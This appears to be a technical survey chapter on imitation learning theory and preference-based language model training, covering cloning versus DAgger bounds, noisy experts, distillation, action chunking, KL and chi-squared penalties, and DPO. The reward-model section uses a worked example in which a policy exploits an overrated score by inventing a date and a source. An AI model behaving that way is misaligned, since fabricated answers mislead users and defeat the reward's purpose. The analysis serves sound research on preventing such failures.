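The bounds in the previous section give DAgger a large advantage over behaviour cloning on long tasks in which the expert can recover from mistakes. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that much of this advantage came from how the proofs counted mistakes. Their sharper bound for cloning matches DAgger's if the expert is deterministic, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and the same policy applies at every step. Later papers change these conditions one at a time, and in several cases interaction with the expert helps again.

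### Counting episodes instead of steps

The bound $H^2\varepsilon$ comes from taking the share of steps on which the learner disagrees with the expert, $\varepsilon$, and assuming that every disagreement falls in a different episode. With $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, 10% of episodes could contain a disagreement. But 100 recorded episodes would almost certainly reveal such a policy, because the chance that none of them shows a disagreement is about 0.003%. After $n$ recorded episodes, the candidates that match all of them disagree with the expert in a share of episodes of order $1/n$, however long the episodes are.

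The theorem concerns cloning with the logarithmic loss, which picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely:

$$\widehat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{h=1}^H \log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)}.$$

The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate, so this policy also makes the recorded episodes as a whole most likely. Let $P^\pi$ be the distribution of entire episodes under $\pi$. The squared Hellinger distance between two such distributions is

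$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ runs over all possible episodes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no episode in common. If the class contains the expert's policy, standard results on maximum likelihood give $D^2(P^{\widehat\pi},P^{\pi_E})\le 2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a deterministic expert and a total reward between 0 and $R$, Foster and colleagues prove

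$$J(\pi_E)-J(\widehat\pi)\ \le\ 4R\,D^2(P^{\widehat\pi},P^{\pi_E}),$$

and conclude that the loss is at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The horizon no longer appears explicitly.

The proof works with the probability $\rho$ that an episode contains at least one disagreement. As in the older proof, the loss is at most $R\rho$. It makes no difference whether we run the expert and ask the learner what it would do, or run the learner and ask the expert. Until the first disagreement both have reached the same states, so $\rho$ is the same either way. This replaces the step in the older proof that cost a factor of $H$. Finally, a deterministic expert never produces an episode in which the learner departs from it, so each such episode adds its whole probability to $D^2$. Hence $\rho\le D^2$. (The paper proves this step with a looser constant, which is the 4 in the theorem.)

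With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 episodes, $R=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the new bound is 8.5. Without constants, the new bound is 0.69, the same as DAgger's for $u=1$, and the older bound for cloning is 69. For a task that either succeeds or fails, $R=1$ and the new bound with constants is 0.085 at any horizon.

If the fit is perfect, the same rate holds without the logarithmic loss, because a deterministic policy that makes no errors on the recorded steps also makes none on the recorded episodes. The choice of loss matters when training stops short of the best fit. A small remaining rate of wrong actions again lowers the return by $RH$ times that rate in the worst case, whereas a small shortfall in log-likelihood per episode lowers it by only about $R$ times the shortfall.

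Practitioners can also estimate the $\rho$ in the $R\rho$ inequality. They can hold back some expert episodes, compute the trained policy's action at every recorded state, and count the episodes with any disagreement. If 300 held-out episodes contain no disagreements, then $\rho$ is at most 1% with 95% confidence, and the policy loses at most 1% of $R$. This test works even if the class does not contain the expert's policy. It requires discrete actions and a deterministic expert, because two runs of a stochastic expert would often disagree.

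### One rule for all steps or one for each

This is consistent with the lower bound of order $SH^2/N$ for finitely many states, because $|\Pi|$ can grow with the horizon. With 100 states and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ policies whose action depends only on the state, so $\log|\Pi|$ is 69. If the policy may use a different rule at each of 100 steps, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ policies and the logarithm is 6,931. The hard environments used to prove the lower bound require policies whose rules can change from step to step.

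For a version of DAgger that uses the logarithmic loss, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order $u\sum_h\log|\Pi_h|/n$, where $\Pi_h$ is the set of rules available at step $h$ and $u$ is the recoverability. The following comparison of the bounds assumes 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, with rewards of at most 1 per step, and omits constants and smaller logarithmic terms.

| Policy class | Cloning | DAgger, $u=1$ | DAgger, $u=100$ |
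|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule at every step | 0.69 | 0.69 | 69 |
| Separate rule for each step | 69 | 0.69 | 69 |

All of these are upper bounds, so the 69 in the first row does not mean that interaction is harmful. Interaction has an advantage in the second row, when mistakes are recoverable. A practitioner can tell which row applies from the policy's design. Most neural-network policies use the same parameters at every step, which puts them closer to the first row.

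In the first row, no interactive method can do better than order $H/n$ in general. Suppose every episode stays in its starting state, and one starting state has probability $1/n$. Two candidate experts differ only in that state, where the right action earns 1 per step. With 1,000 training episodes of 100 steps, the rare state has a 37% chance of never appearing. The learner then has to guess, which makes its overall expected loss about 0.018. Access to the expert doesn't help, because the learner cannot choose its starting state.

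Interaction can help when the learner is able to reach states where the expert's label is informative. Foster and colleagues give an example by adding a state that the learner can reach on purpose and where the expert's label shows which of the two candidates it is. A few episodes are then enough to identify the expert, whatever the horizon. Cloning doesn't benefit because the expert never visits that state, and DAgger doesn't because its policies imitate the expert and so avoid it too. Both still have error on the order of $H/n$. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived. In practice, someone could look for such states by training several policies on the same recordings and finding reachable states where they disagree.

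### Longer episodes in experiments

The same paper tested the prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and on the Atari game BeamRider. Episode lengths ranged from 50 to 500 steps, with rewards rescaled so that the expert's average return was 1 at every length. The expert acted deterministically, and the learner had the same network architecture, which guaranteed realizability. For a given number of recorded episodes, the lost return hardly changed with length on Walker2d and fell slightly on BeamRider. The paper suggests that longer episodes may have helped because they contain more data.

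The result was different in a third task, where a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Its losses grew with the length of the string even though it shared parameters across steps. The weights of the expert network also grew, which suggests that longer strings required a more complex policy. The same pattern appeared more weakly in a task where a simulated car had to avoid obstacles. The bound is independent of the horizon only if the policy does not become harder to learn as the task gets longer.

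The Walker2d experiments also compared ways to predict a policy's return from expert data. Some policies trained with squared error instead of the logarithmic loss had nearly the same validation error but quite different returns. The whole-episode distance still tracked the returns well.

### Experts that act at random or by mistake

If the expert is random, the bound for cloning has a further term of order

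$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own random choices change its return. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never more than $R^2$. With $R=1$, 1,000 candidates and 1,000 episodes, this term can be 0.083, twelve times the 0.0069 for a deterministic expert. When rewards can add up to $H$, the worst case takes on the order of $H^2$ episodes even if all steps share one rule. Foster and colleagues prove that interactive methods face the same lower bound, so randomness alone gives them no advantage.

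The situation changes when the random actions are mistakes that the learner should not copy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that at each step the expert follows a good policy $\pi^\star$ with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise takes an action from a noise distribution $\nu$:

$$\pi^\star_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^\star+\eta\,\nu.$$

The learner sees only the noisy expert, but the guarantee compares the learner with $\pi^\star$. A perfect copy of the noisy expert would satisfy the earlier theorem but still perform poorly. With $\eta=0.2$, it would complete 31 steps without a slip in only 0.1% of episodes.

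Suppose that any slip leads to a dead end. To learn the right action at the last of 31 steps, a cloning learner needs recordings that reach that step, and only about one in 800 does. With 100 steps, only one in four billion reaches the last step. An interactive learner that has mastered the earlier steps can reach the last one without slipping. If it asks the expert there eleven times, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

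Sriraman and colleagues prove that this difference holds in general. Once $\eta$ exceeds about $1/H$, the number of episodes that any offline method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with $H$. An interactive learner that knows the noise distribution needs on the order of $H^2\log|\Pi|/(\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2)$ rounds to come within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi^\star$, which is optimal up to a factor of $H$. If $\pi^\star$ is deterministic, the learner need not know the noise, provided it is not too strong. When no action receives more than a share $q$ of the noise, the number of rounds is of order

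$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon\,\big(1-\eta(1+q)\big)^2}.$$

If we ignore constants, this is about 116 rounds for any horizon when there are 1,000 candidates, the noise is spread evenly over seven actions, $\eta=0.2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the total reward is at most 1.

If someone can tell right actions from wrong ones, they can estimate $\eta$ from a sample of the expert's decisions and multiply it by the number of steps to get the expected number of slips per recording. With $\eta=0.001$ and 100 steps, 90% of recordings contain no slip, and the noise does little harm to cloning. With $\eta=0.05$, fewer than 1% contain none.

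In language modelling, the interactive approach is called on-policy distillation. A student model writes a text, and the expert, a teacher model, scores each token (a word or piece of a word). In NAIL, a variant developed by Sriraman and colleagues, the student writes during training as it will afterwards, for example by always choosing its most likely token. The training loss adds the teacher's noise to the student's predictions before comparing them with the teacher's predictions, so the student does not have to imitate the noise.

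The experiments compared NAIL with cloning and standard on-policy distillation on two tasks. The first was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with an expert corrupted at a rate of 0 or 20%. The second was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher that generated text at a temperature of 1 or 4. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. NAIL did about as well as the other two methods when there was little noise and far better when the noise was strong. A temperature of 4 is much higher than people normally use, so the GSM-8K result is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than for the size of the benefit in ordinary distillation.

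### Learners that cannot copy the expert

Misspecification means that the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's policy, which more data cannot fix. For example, a human driver may understand a police officer's hand signals that a car's cameras cannot make out, or a robot with different joints may be unable to reproduce a person's movements.

If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert on a share $\varepsilon$ of steps, cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions can lose on the order of $RH\varepsilon$, so the bound depends on the horizon again. With $R=H$, this is the older bound $H^2\varepsilon$, and more recordings do not reduce it. Cloning with the logarithmic loss avoids this dependence only under a stricter assumption about how closely some candidate matches the expert's distribution over whole episodes. In 2025, Rohatgi and colleagues proved that standard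 next-token prediction can have an error of order $H$ times the best candidate's, when error is measured as a distance between distributions over whole episodes.

A learner that has to make some mistakes should make the cheap ones, and recordings of the expert don't show which ones are cheap. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* argues that the learner has to act in the environment to find out, though it need not query the expert. The paper first shows what is possible for a learner that already knows where each candidate policy would go. Its STILE algorithm compares the candidates' occupancy distributions with the expert's recordings and picks the closest. The loss is at most

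$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\|d^\pi-d^{\pi_E}\|_1$$

plus a sampling error of order $\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N}/(1-\gamma)$ for $N$ recorded steps. Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all states and actions.

With an effective horizon of 100 and a best candidate whose distribution differs from the expert's by 0.001 in total, the first term is 0.3. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta=0.05$, reducing the sampling error to 0.3 takes about 1.1 million recorded steps, ignoring constants. Keeping the difference in distribution to 0.001 is stricter than keeping disagreement to 0.1% of steps, because one rare mistake can also change the states that follow.

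STILE is not practical with many candidates. The practical methods in the paper train the learner by trial and error and start its practice episodes from states in the expert's recordings, which reduces the exploration needed. This can fail if the learner cannot reach those states. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get to that point. The paper proves that starting states from other sources, such as recordings of a mediocre robot, help if they cover the states that the best policy available to the learner would visit. Its experiments on simulated control and locomotion tasks support this.

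The learner's disagreement with the expert on held-out expert episodes can reveal misspecification. If more recordings no longer reduce this disagreement but a larger network or more sensors do, the policy class was too small.

### A smaller student and a larger teacher

Distillation into a smaller language model is a common case of misspecification. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on their order:

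$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}.$$

Forward KL puts the teacher's distribution first, and reverse KL puts the student's first. Suppose the teacher gives two good answers equally often, and the student always gives one of them. Forward KL is then infinite because the student never gives the other answer, while reverse KL is only $\log 2\approx0.69$. Reverse KL therefore suits a student that can reproduce only part of what the teacher does.

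Since reverse KL averages over the student's own texts, one might expect that the student has to write them during training. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, show that it doesn't have to. They look for a guarantee of the form

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\widehat\pi}\|P^{\pi_E})\ \le\ C_{\text{app}}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi}\|P^{\pi_E})+C_{\text{est}}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T},$$

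where $T$ is the number of texts. If the teacher reveals its probabilities for all possible next tokens, the best achievable coefficients are of the same order with texts by the teacher and with texts by the student. Both grow in proportion to a number $B$ that limits how unevenly the divergence is spread over texts.

If the teacher reveals only the probability of the chosen token, interaction can be worse than learning from the teacher's own texts. Those texts show which tokens the teacher prefers, while a low probability for the student's token doesn't show which token would have been better. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate students and at least 1,000 tokens, and no student makes any text more than $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely as the teacher does. Ignoring constants, the lower bound for learning from the student's texts is then about 126 times the rate achievable with the teacher's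 texts.

Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual training objectives, including those modelled on DAgger. These objectives score a candidate student on states that earlier policies reached, even if the candidate would rarely reach them. Suppose a bad student reaches some state in half its texts, and a good student reaches it in one text in 1,000. The good student's predictions have a divergence of 10 there and zero elsewhere. Its average divergence is 5 on the bad student's texts but only 0.01 on its own. If the bad student's divergence is 4, the objective selects the bad student, and training continues to collect misleading texts. The paper proves that this can happen with only two candidates and two steps.

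Their remedy weights each loss by the candidate's probability of reaching the state divided by the same probability for the student that wrote the text, capped at 1. In the example, the weight is 0.002 and the good student's divergence comes out as 0.01. They also cap the total loss for each text.

None of these formulas contains the horizon $H$ explicitly, but $B$ can grow with it. If the divergence at each step is at most $G$, then in general $B$ is only guaranteed to be at most $HG$ (or 1, if that is larger). A practitioner knows which probabilities the teacher provides and can estimate a student's reverse KL by sampling texts from the student and comparing their probabilities under the student and the teacher.

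### Learning what the expert's actions are worth

An expert driver may choose between two equally fast roads by some habit that no small network could predict. A cloning learner would try to imitate this habit even though it doesn't affect travel time, while a value function only has to give both roads the same value. Viano and colleagues therefore assume that some class $\mathcal Q$ contains the expert's action values $Q^{\pi_E}$, rather than that the learner can represent the expert's policy.

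Their algorithm, OVI, learns a separate rule for each step in order, as forward training does. On the expert-labelled states at step $h$, it looks for a rule $\pi_h$ that makes

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_{s_h}\big[Q_h(s_h,\pi_E)-Q_h(s_h,\pi_h)\big]$$

as small as possible. As noted earlier, the maximum over $\mathcal Q$ takes the place of the unknown $Q^{\pi_E}$ in the performance difference lemma. Learning one step at a time keeps the distribution of states fixed while the algorithm fits the rule for that step.

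The proven number of expert queries is of order

$$\frac{H^5R^4\log A\,\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. It does not depend on the complexity of the expert's policy, but it is very large. With ten steps, five actions, 1,000 candidate value functions, $R=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 16 billion before further logarithmic factors.

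Recordings alone are not enough under this assumption. Suppose the expert always takes the left road, but the right road has the same value. The learner may then take the right road, but the recordings don't show how to handle its junctions. An interactive learner gets expert labels at those junctions. Viano and colleagues prove that, without stronger assumptions, any offline method needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class. An important group of value-based methods can fail even with unlimited recordings.

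The experiments used an expert network 64 units wide and narrower networks for the learner. Offline methods received ten expert episodes, and interactive methods had ten rounds of queries. Over 50 repetitions, OVI earned higher returns than cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, and its lead was greatest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Neither interaction nor value functions alone produced the same gain. Ten rounds involve far fewer than 16 billion queries, so the bound is a poor guide to how much data the method needs in practice.

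A two-decision example by Foster and colleagues shows that interaction can help with representation even when the horizon is short. The expert's first action is random in a complicated way, and its second is simple. Any offline method that returns a policy from the class $\Pi$ has to learn the complicated part, which takes a number of episodes proportional to $\log|\Pi|$. DAgger needs only a handful of episodes, however large the class is, because it can choose a bad first action and learn to correct it with the second.

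A practitioner who doesn't see rewards can ask the expert whether several actions are interchangeable, but cannot check whether a class contains the expert's values.

### When actions are continuous

All the bounds based on disagreement need discrete actions. If the expert turns a steering wheel by 10 degrees and the learner by 10.001, they disagree. With continuous actions like these, almost every episode contains a disagreement, so the bound $R\rho$ is useless.

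Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the difficulty is real and not an artifact of the proof. They consider smooth systems in which the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially fast, both with no control and under the expert's control. Even in some families of these systems, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings can have an error when deployed that is exponentially larger in the horizon than the best achievable error on the expert's states. The result holds for cloning, offline reinforcement learning and any other method that cannot interact further.

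Suppose, for example, that a deviation shrinks to 80% of its size at each step if the controller does nothing. A correction equal to 40% of the deviation shrinks it to 40% of its size if applied in the right direction but grows it to 120% if applied in the wrong one. At that rate, an error of one millionth grows to about 83 in 100 steps. The expert never deviates in this way, so its recordings don't show which direction is right. Doing nothing would be safe, but it would not match the expert's recorded actions. The construction uses two systems that fit the recordings, and no smooth policy can match the expert and remain stable in both.

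In a simulation of such a system, the standard clone's errors grew steadily. Random control and no control did worse than every learned policy at first, but later did better. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than the standard clone, and better still when it chose four or eight actions at once.

The theorem does not apply to policies that change abruptly, use memory, or vary their randomness from state to state. Knowing how the system responds to control would also remove the ambiguity about how to correct deviations. Plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's path and the expert's control is stabilising. But if the system may amplify disturbances, every offline method has exponential error growth in the worst case. An expert who labelled the learner's deviations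 would show which way to correct them.

Walker2d also has continuous actions, but the clones there did no worse over 500 steps than over 50, so some systems avoid the worst-case exponential growth. Someone with access to a system can check for this growth by pushing the system slightly off the expert's path and seeing whether the learned policy brings it back. They can also check whether the recordings include such deviations.

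### Why robots choose several actions at once

Most current robot policies learned by cloning use action chunking, which means they predict a series of actions from one observation and carry out several before taking another observation. The usual explanation for why this helps is that it shortens the horizon. With chunks of ten, a 100-step task has only ten decisions, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

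In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this with delayed policies. A delayed policy chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on what the robot saw several steps earlier. It still makes 100 decisions in 100 steps, so the delay doesn't shorten its horizon. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, delayed policies did at least as well as chunked ones.

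The demonstrations suggested that this is because people do not act only on what they see at that moment. The demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, and any observation delayed by less than 18 steps predicted it better than the current one. The researchers also found that acting on older observations reduces compounding errors, even without a shorter horizon. In some settings delay alone did not match chunking. They attribute the remaining difference to an averaging effect, because a network that predicts many steps ahead learns many different relations between observations and actions. Using the same network with a randomly chosen delay matched chunking in all their simulated and real tasks.

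In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues varied the expert to study how many actions a robot should carry out before observing again. Their policies saw only the two latest observations and learned from at least 200 demonstrations. When the expert's action depended only on the current state, success fell almost steadily as the robot carried out more actions between observations. Longer runs of actions helped mainly when the expert relied on memory. On a furniture-assembly task, the best run length depended much more on the expert than on measures against compounding errors, including a variant of DAgger.

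An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helps on a tool-hanging task even when the expert has no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the study's training set was too small. Its expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only the successes may have made the remaining demonstrations depend on more than the current state. The relative importance of compounding errors may therefore vary with the task and the amount of data.

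The learner's class also fails to contain the expert's policy when the expert uses memory and the class can use only the latest observation. Fixing this does not require further access to the expert. When Zeng and colleagues gave the policies a long enough record of past observations, the advantage of chunking disappeared, and the policies that used a new observation at every step did best. A practitioner can test for expert memory by checking whether older observations improve the prediction of the expert's next action on held-out demonstrations.

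## Learned rewards and language model training

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often start without a reward function. They ask people to choose the better of two responses and train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to predict those choices. Then they train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The prompt is the state, a complete response is the action and the language model is the policy. Like the value estimates in earlier sections, the reward model is fitted on one distribution and used on another.

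### One overrated answer

Most theory about such comparisons assumes the Bradley–Terry model. If $r$ is the true reward, people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}.$$

Only the difference in reward matters. A difference of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time.

Suppose someone asks a language model when a small museum opened. The reference model (the model before this round of training) nearly always answers that it isn't sure, and that answer has a true reward of 0.3. One time in 10,000, it invents a date and a source, and that answer has a true reward of 0. The reward model correctly gives the first answer 0.3 but gives the invented one 1.

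If both responses in each comparison come from the reference model, the invented date appears in about one comparison in 5,000. The predicted preference in those comparisons is off by only 24 percentage points, so the reward model would look almost perfect when tested on held-out comparisons. But a policy that maximises the score gives the invented date every time. With 1,000 training comparisons, there is an 82% chance that none contains the invented date, in which case the date's score depends entirely on how the network extrapolates from other answers.

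Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure the reward model's error as an average over the data distribution, relative to the range of the true reward. Regret is the final policy's lost return, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. If the data distribution gives every state-action pair positive probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. How small the error must be depends on the probability of the rarest pair. In the museum example, the invented date looks best only if its score is too high by at least 0.3 relative to the honest answer's, so an average error below 0.00003 would rule this out.

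The negative half of the theorem fixes the error $\varepsilon$ first. Suppose some policy has regret of at least $L$, and the states and actions it visits make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model can then assign the maximum reward to those states and actions and match the true reward everywhere else. Its average error is below $\varepsilon$, yet the bad policy is optimal under it. If a prompt has more than 1,000 different bad answers, any data distribution gives at least one of them a probability below 0.001, so no choice of distribution avoids the problem when $\varepsilon=0.001$.

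The theorem shows that such a reward model exists but not that training will produce it, and it assumes the policy is fully optimal for the learned reward. Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for policies trained with the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

### What a KL penalty allows

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a weight $\beta$. Training then maximises

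$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned score. The best policy has the closed form

$$\pi(a)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\frac{e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r/\beta}\big].$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, $Z$ is at least 1, so no response becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. For $\beta=0.1$ that limit is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A very rare response that scores 1 comes close to this limit when nearly all others score 0.

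If the comparisons came from the reference model, this factor also bounds the new policy's concentrability coefficient. By the change of measure used for Bellman residuals, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the data then guarantees only that the new policy's average error is at most $\sqrt{22{,}000}\times0.01\approx1.5$, which is more than the whole range of the reward.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which squares the probability ratio instead of taking its logarithm:

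$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

With this penalty alone, the best policy multiplies the probability of $a$ by $1+(\hat r(a)-c)/\beta$, or by zero if this factor is negative. The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The largest possible factor is now $1+1/\beta$, which is 11 for $\beta=0.1$. The table shows how often the best policy gives the invented date in the museum example.

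| Penalty weight $\beta$ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33% | 0.045% |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 0.08% |
| 0.05 | 99.2% | 0.15% |

At $\beta=0.1$, the policy trained with the KL penalty gives the invented date almost 1,000 times as often as the reference model does. Its KL divergence from the reference model is still only 0.59, so the penalty is 0.059, which is less than the 0.069 gain in average score.

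The chi-squared divergence is also the quantity that limits how the reward model's error carries over to a new policy. Rewriting the average over $\pi$ as an average over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi|\hat r-r|\le\sqrt{\bar C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]},\qquad \bar C^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\Big]=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

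Here $\bar C^\pi$ is the average density ratio, whereas the concentrability coefficient is the largest. For the policy with the KL penalty of 0.1, $\bar C^\pi$ is 98 and the inequality gives 0.099, almost exactly the true average error. (With comparisons, the data determine scores only up to a constant, so the actual proof compares differences in score.)

A chi-squared penalty can still let a policy strongly favor better responses. Suppose 10% of the reference model's responses have a reward of 0.9 and the rest have 0.3. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the penalty gives the better responses 64% of the time, and with $\beta=0.05$ it always gives them. However, a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 stays rare at these settings, even if its high reward is accurate. Pessimistic algorithms in offline reinforcement learning have the same drawback.

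### Preference tuning without a reward model

Rearranging the closed form for the KL penalty gives a score of $\beta\log z$ plus a constant, where $z=\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is the probability ratio. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, which corresponds to using both penalties together.

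If the policy class contains the best policy under this combined penalty, and the comparisons come from the reference model, χPO's loss against a comparator $\pi'$ is at most of order

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\bar C^{\pi'}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the range of the true reward, $V_{\max}$ is the range of the scores that the policies imply, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. Only the comparator needs good coverage. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model and appears in other analyses too. If one response is far better than another, people nearly always choose it, so their choices carry little information about how much better it is. The factor is 7.4 for $R_{\max}=1$ and 22,000 for $R_{\max}=5$. The bound also requires a value of $\beta$ suited to the comparator's coverage, which is unknown in advance. If $\beta$ is chosen without knowing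 the coverage, the bound scales with $\bar C^{\pi'}$ instead of its square root.

Huang and colleagues give an example of how DPO can fail. The reference model gives a safe response half the time, with reward 1/2. Two rare responses each have probability $1/(2n)$, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and all other responses have reward 0. After $n=1{,}000$ comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response has appeared, in which case the data contain no information about which of the two is good. If the fitted model happens to rank the wrong one higher, DPO with $\beta=0.05$ produces a model that gives it 96% of the time. The probability of the safe response falls from 50% to 4%, even though it wins 62% of its comparisons with the other responses in such data on average. This is one way DPO can lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses, which researchers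 have seen in practice.

A larger $\beta$ avoids the failure in this example. With $\beta=0.145$, DPO does only about 0.03 worse than the safe response. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that no value of $\beta$ makes DPO competitive with χPO.

Their guarantee stops applying if the comparisons come from some other model, because a penalty measures coverage only if its reference is the distribution that produced the data. Such a mismatch is common because developers reuse published preference datasets. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study a prompt with three possible responses. The data contain mostly the best response and a single comparison with a bad one. If the rewards differ by 1, the bad response wins that comparison 27% of the time. The initial model gives all three responses equally often, so staying close to it doesn't keep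 the bad response rare. They prove that the loss exceeds 0.15 with probability at least 10% for DPO and two related methods at any setting, and for χPO with $\beta\le1/3$.

They also describe the opposite failure, in which a good response has few comparisons and loses by chance, so training makes a good initial model worse. A guarantee against well-covered comparators does not prevent this, because the initial model may be poorly covered. Their method trains the model against the least favourable reward that fits the data and gradually adjusts the labels of comparisons that look unreliable. It scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers.

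### Sampling from the current model

DPO's loss depends only on the responses in its dataset. Suppose a reference model gives responses $a$ and $b$ 49.5% of the time each and $c$ 1% of the time, and the data compare only $a$ with $b$. If the reward of $a$ is 1 higher than that of $b$ and $\beta=1$, DPO's loss is lowest when $a$ is about 2.7 times as likely as $b$. A policy that gives $a$ 72%, $b$ 27% and $c$ 1% of the time achieves this, but so does one that gives $c$ 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% between $a$ and $b$ in the same proportion. The network and the details of training determine which policy DPO learns.

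A method that samples from the current model during training, such as reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, would distinguish the two policies. Samples from the second policy would show a KL divergence of about 4.5 from the reference model, and with $\beta=1$ the resulting penalty exceeds any possible gain in score. Earlier proofs that Huang and colleagues cite give plain DPO a bound that depends on the coverage of every policy in the class, even when the comparator is well covered. By contrast, with a fixed reward model and an exact penalty, the reward model needs to be accurate only for policies whose possible gain in score is at least as large as their penalty. For scores between 0 and 1, those are the policies within a KL divergence of $1/\beta$ from the reference model. That set can still be large, as the factor of 22,000 shows.

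Collecting new comparisons on those samples also repairs the reward model. In the museum example with $\beta=0.1$, the first round of training raises the share of invented dates to about 10%. 100 new comparisons contain 200 responses, so about 20 would be invented dates, and people would mark them down. As in on-policy distillation, the labels cover the responses that the current policy produces. Huang and colleagues agree that this mitigates the problem but note that such feedback is costly and often impractical to gather.

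New labels may not correct the low score of a rare but excellent response, because training makes the response rarer still and it may never appear in a comparison. Finding it requires deliberate exploration. One offline method adds a term to DPO's loss that favours responses typical of the reference model. Xie and colleagues proved guarantees for an online method that reverses the sign of this term, just as optimistic algorithms reverse the sign of the pessimistic penalty. The online method works for general policy classes, while Huang and colleagues proved that the offline one can fail.

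### Labels for whole trajectories

So far a response has counted as one action, but a response of 100 tokens is also a sequence of 100 decisions, and people usually judge only the finished text. The density ratios for single steps can multiply, as in importance sampling. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) shows that the largest ratio can be $C$ for single steps and $C^H$ for whole trajectories of $H$ steps. With $C=1.1$ and $H=100$, $C^H$ is about 14,000.

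They also prove that single-step coverage isn't always enough. Suppose the learner chooses A or B at each of two steps, and the data contain only the trajectories AB and BA, equally often. Both trajectories have a total reward of 1 whether A earns 1 at each step and B earns nothing, or the reverse. The best trajectory is AA in the first case and BB in the second, but the two cases can't be distinguished from total rewards for AB and BA, however many are collected. Yet each action makes up half of the data at each step, so the single-step coefficient is only 2. Labels for individual steps would show which action earns the reward.

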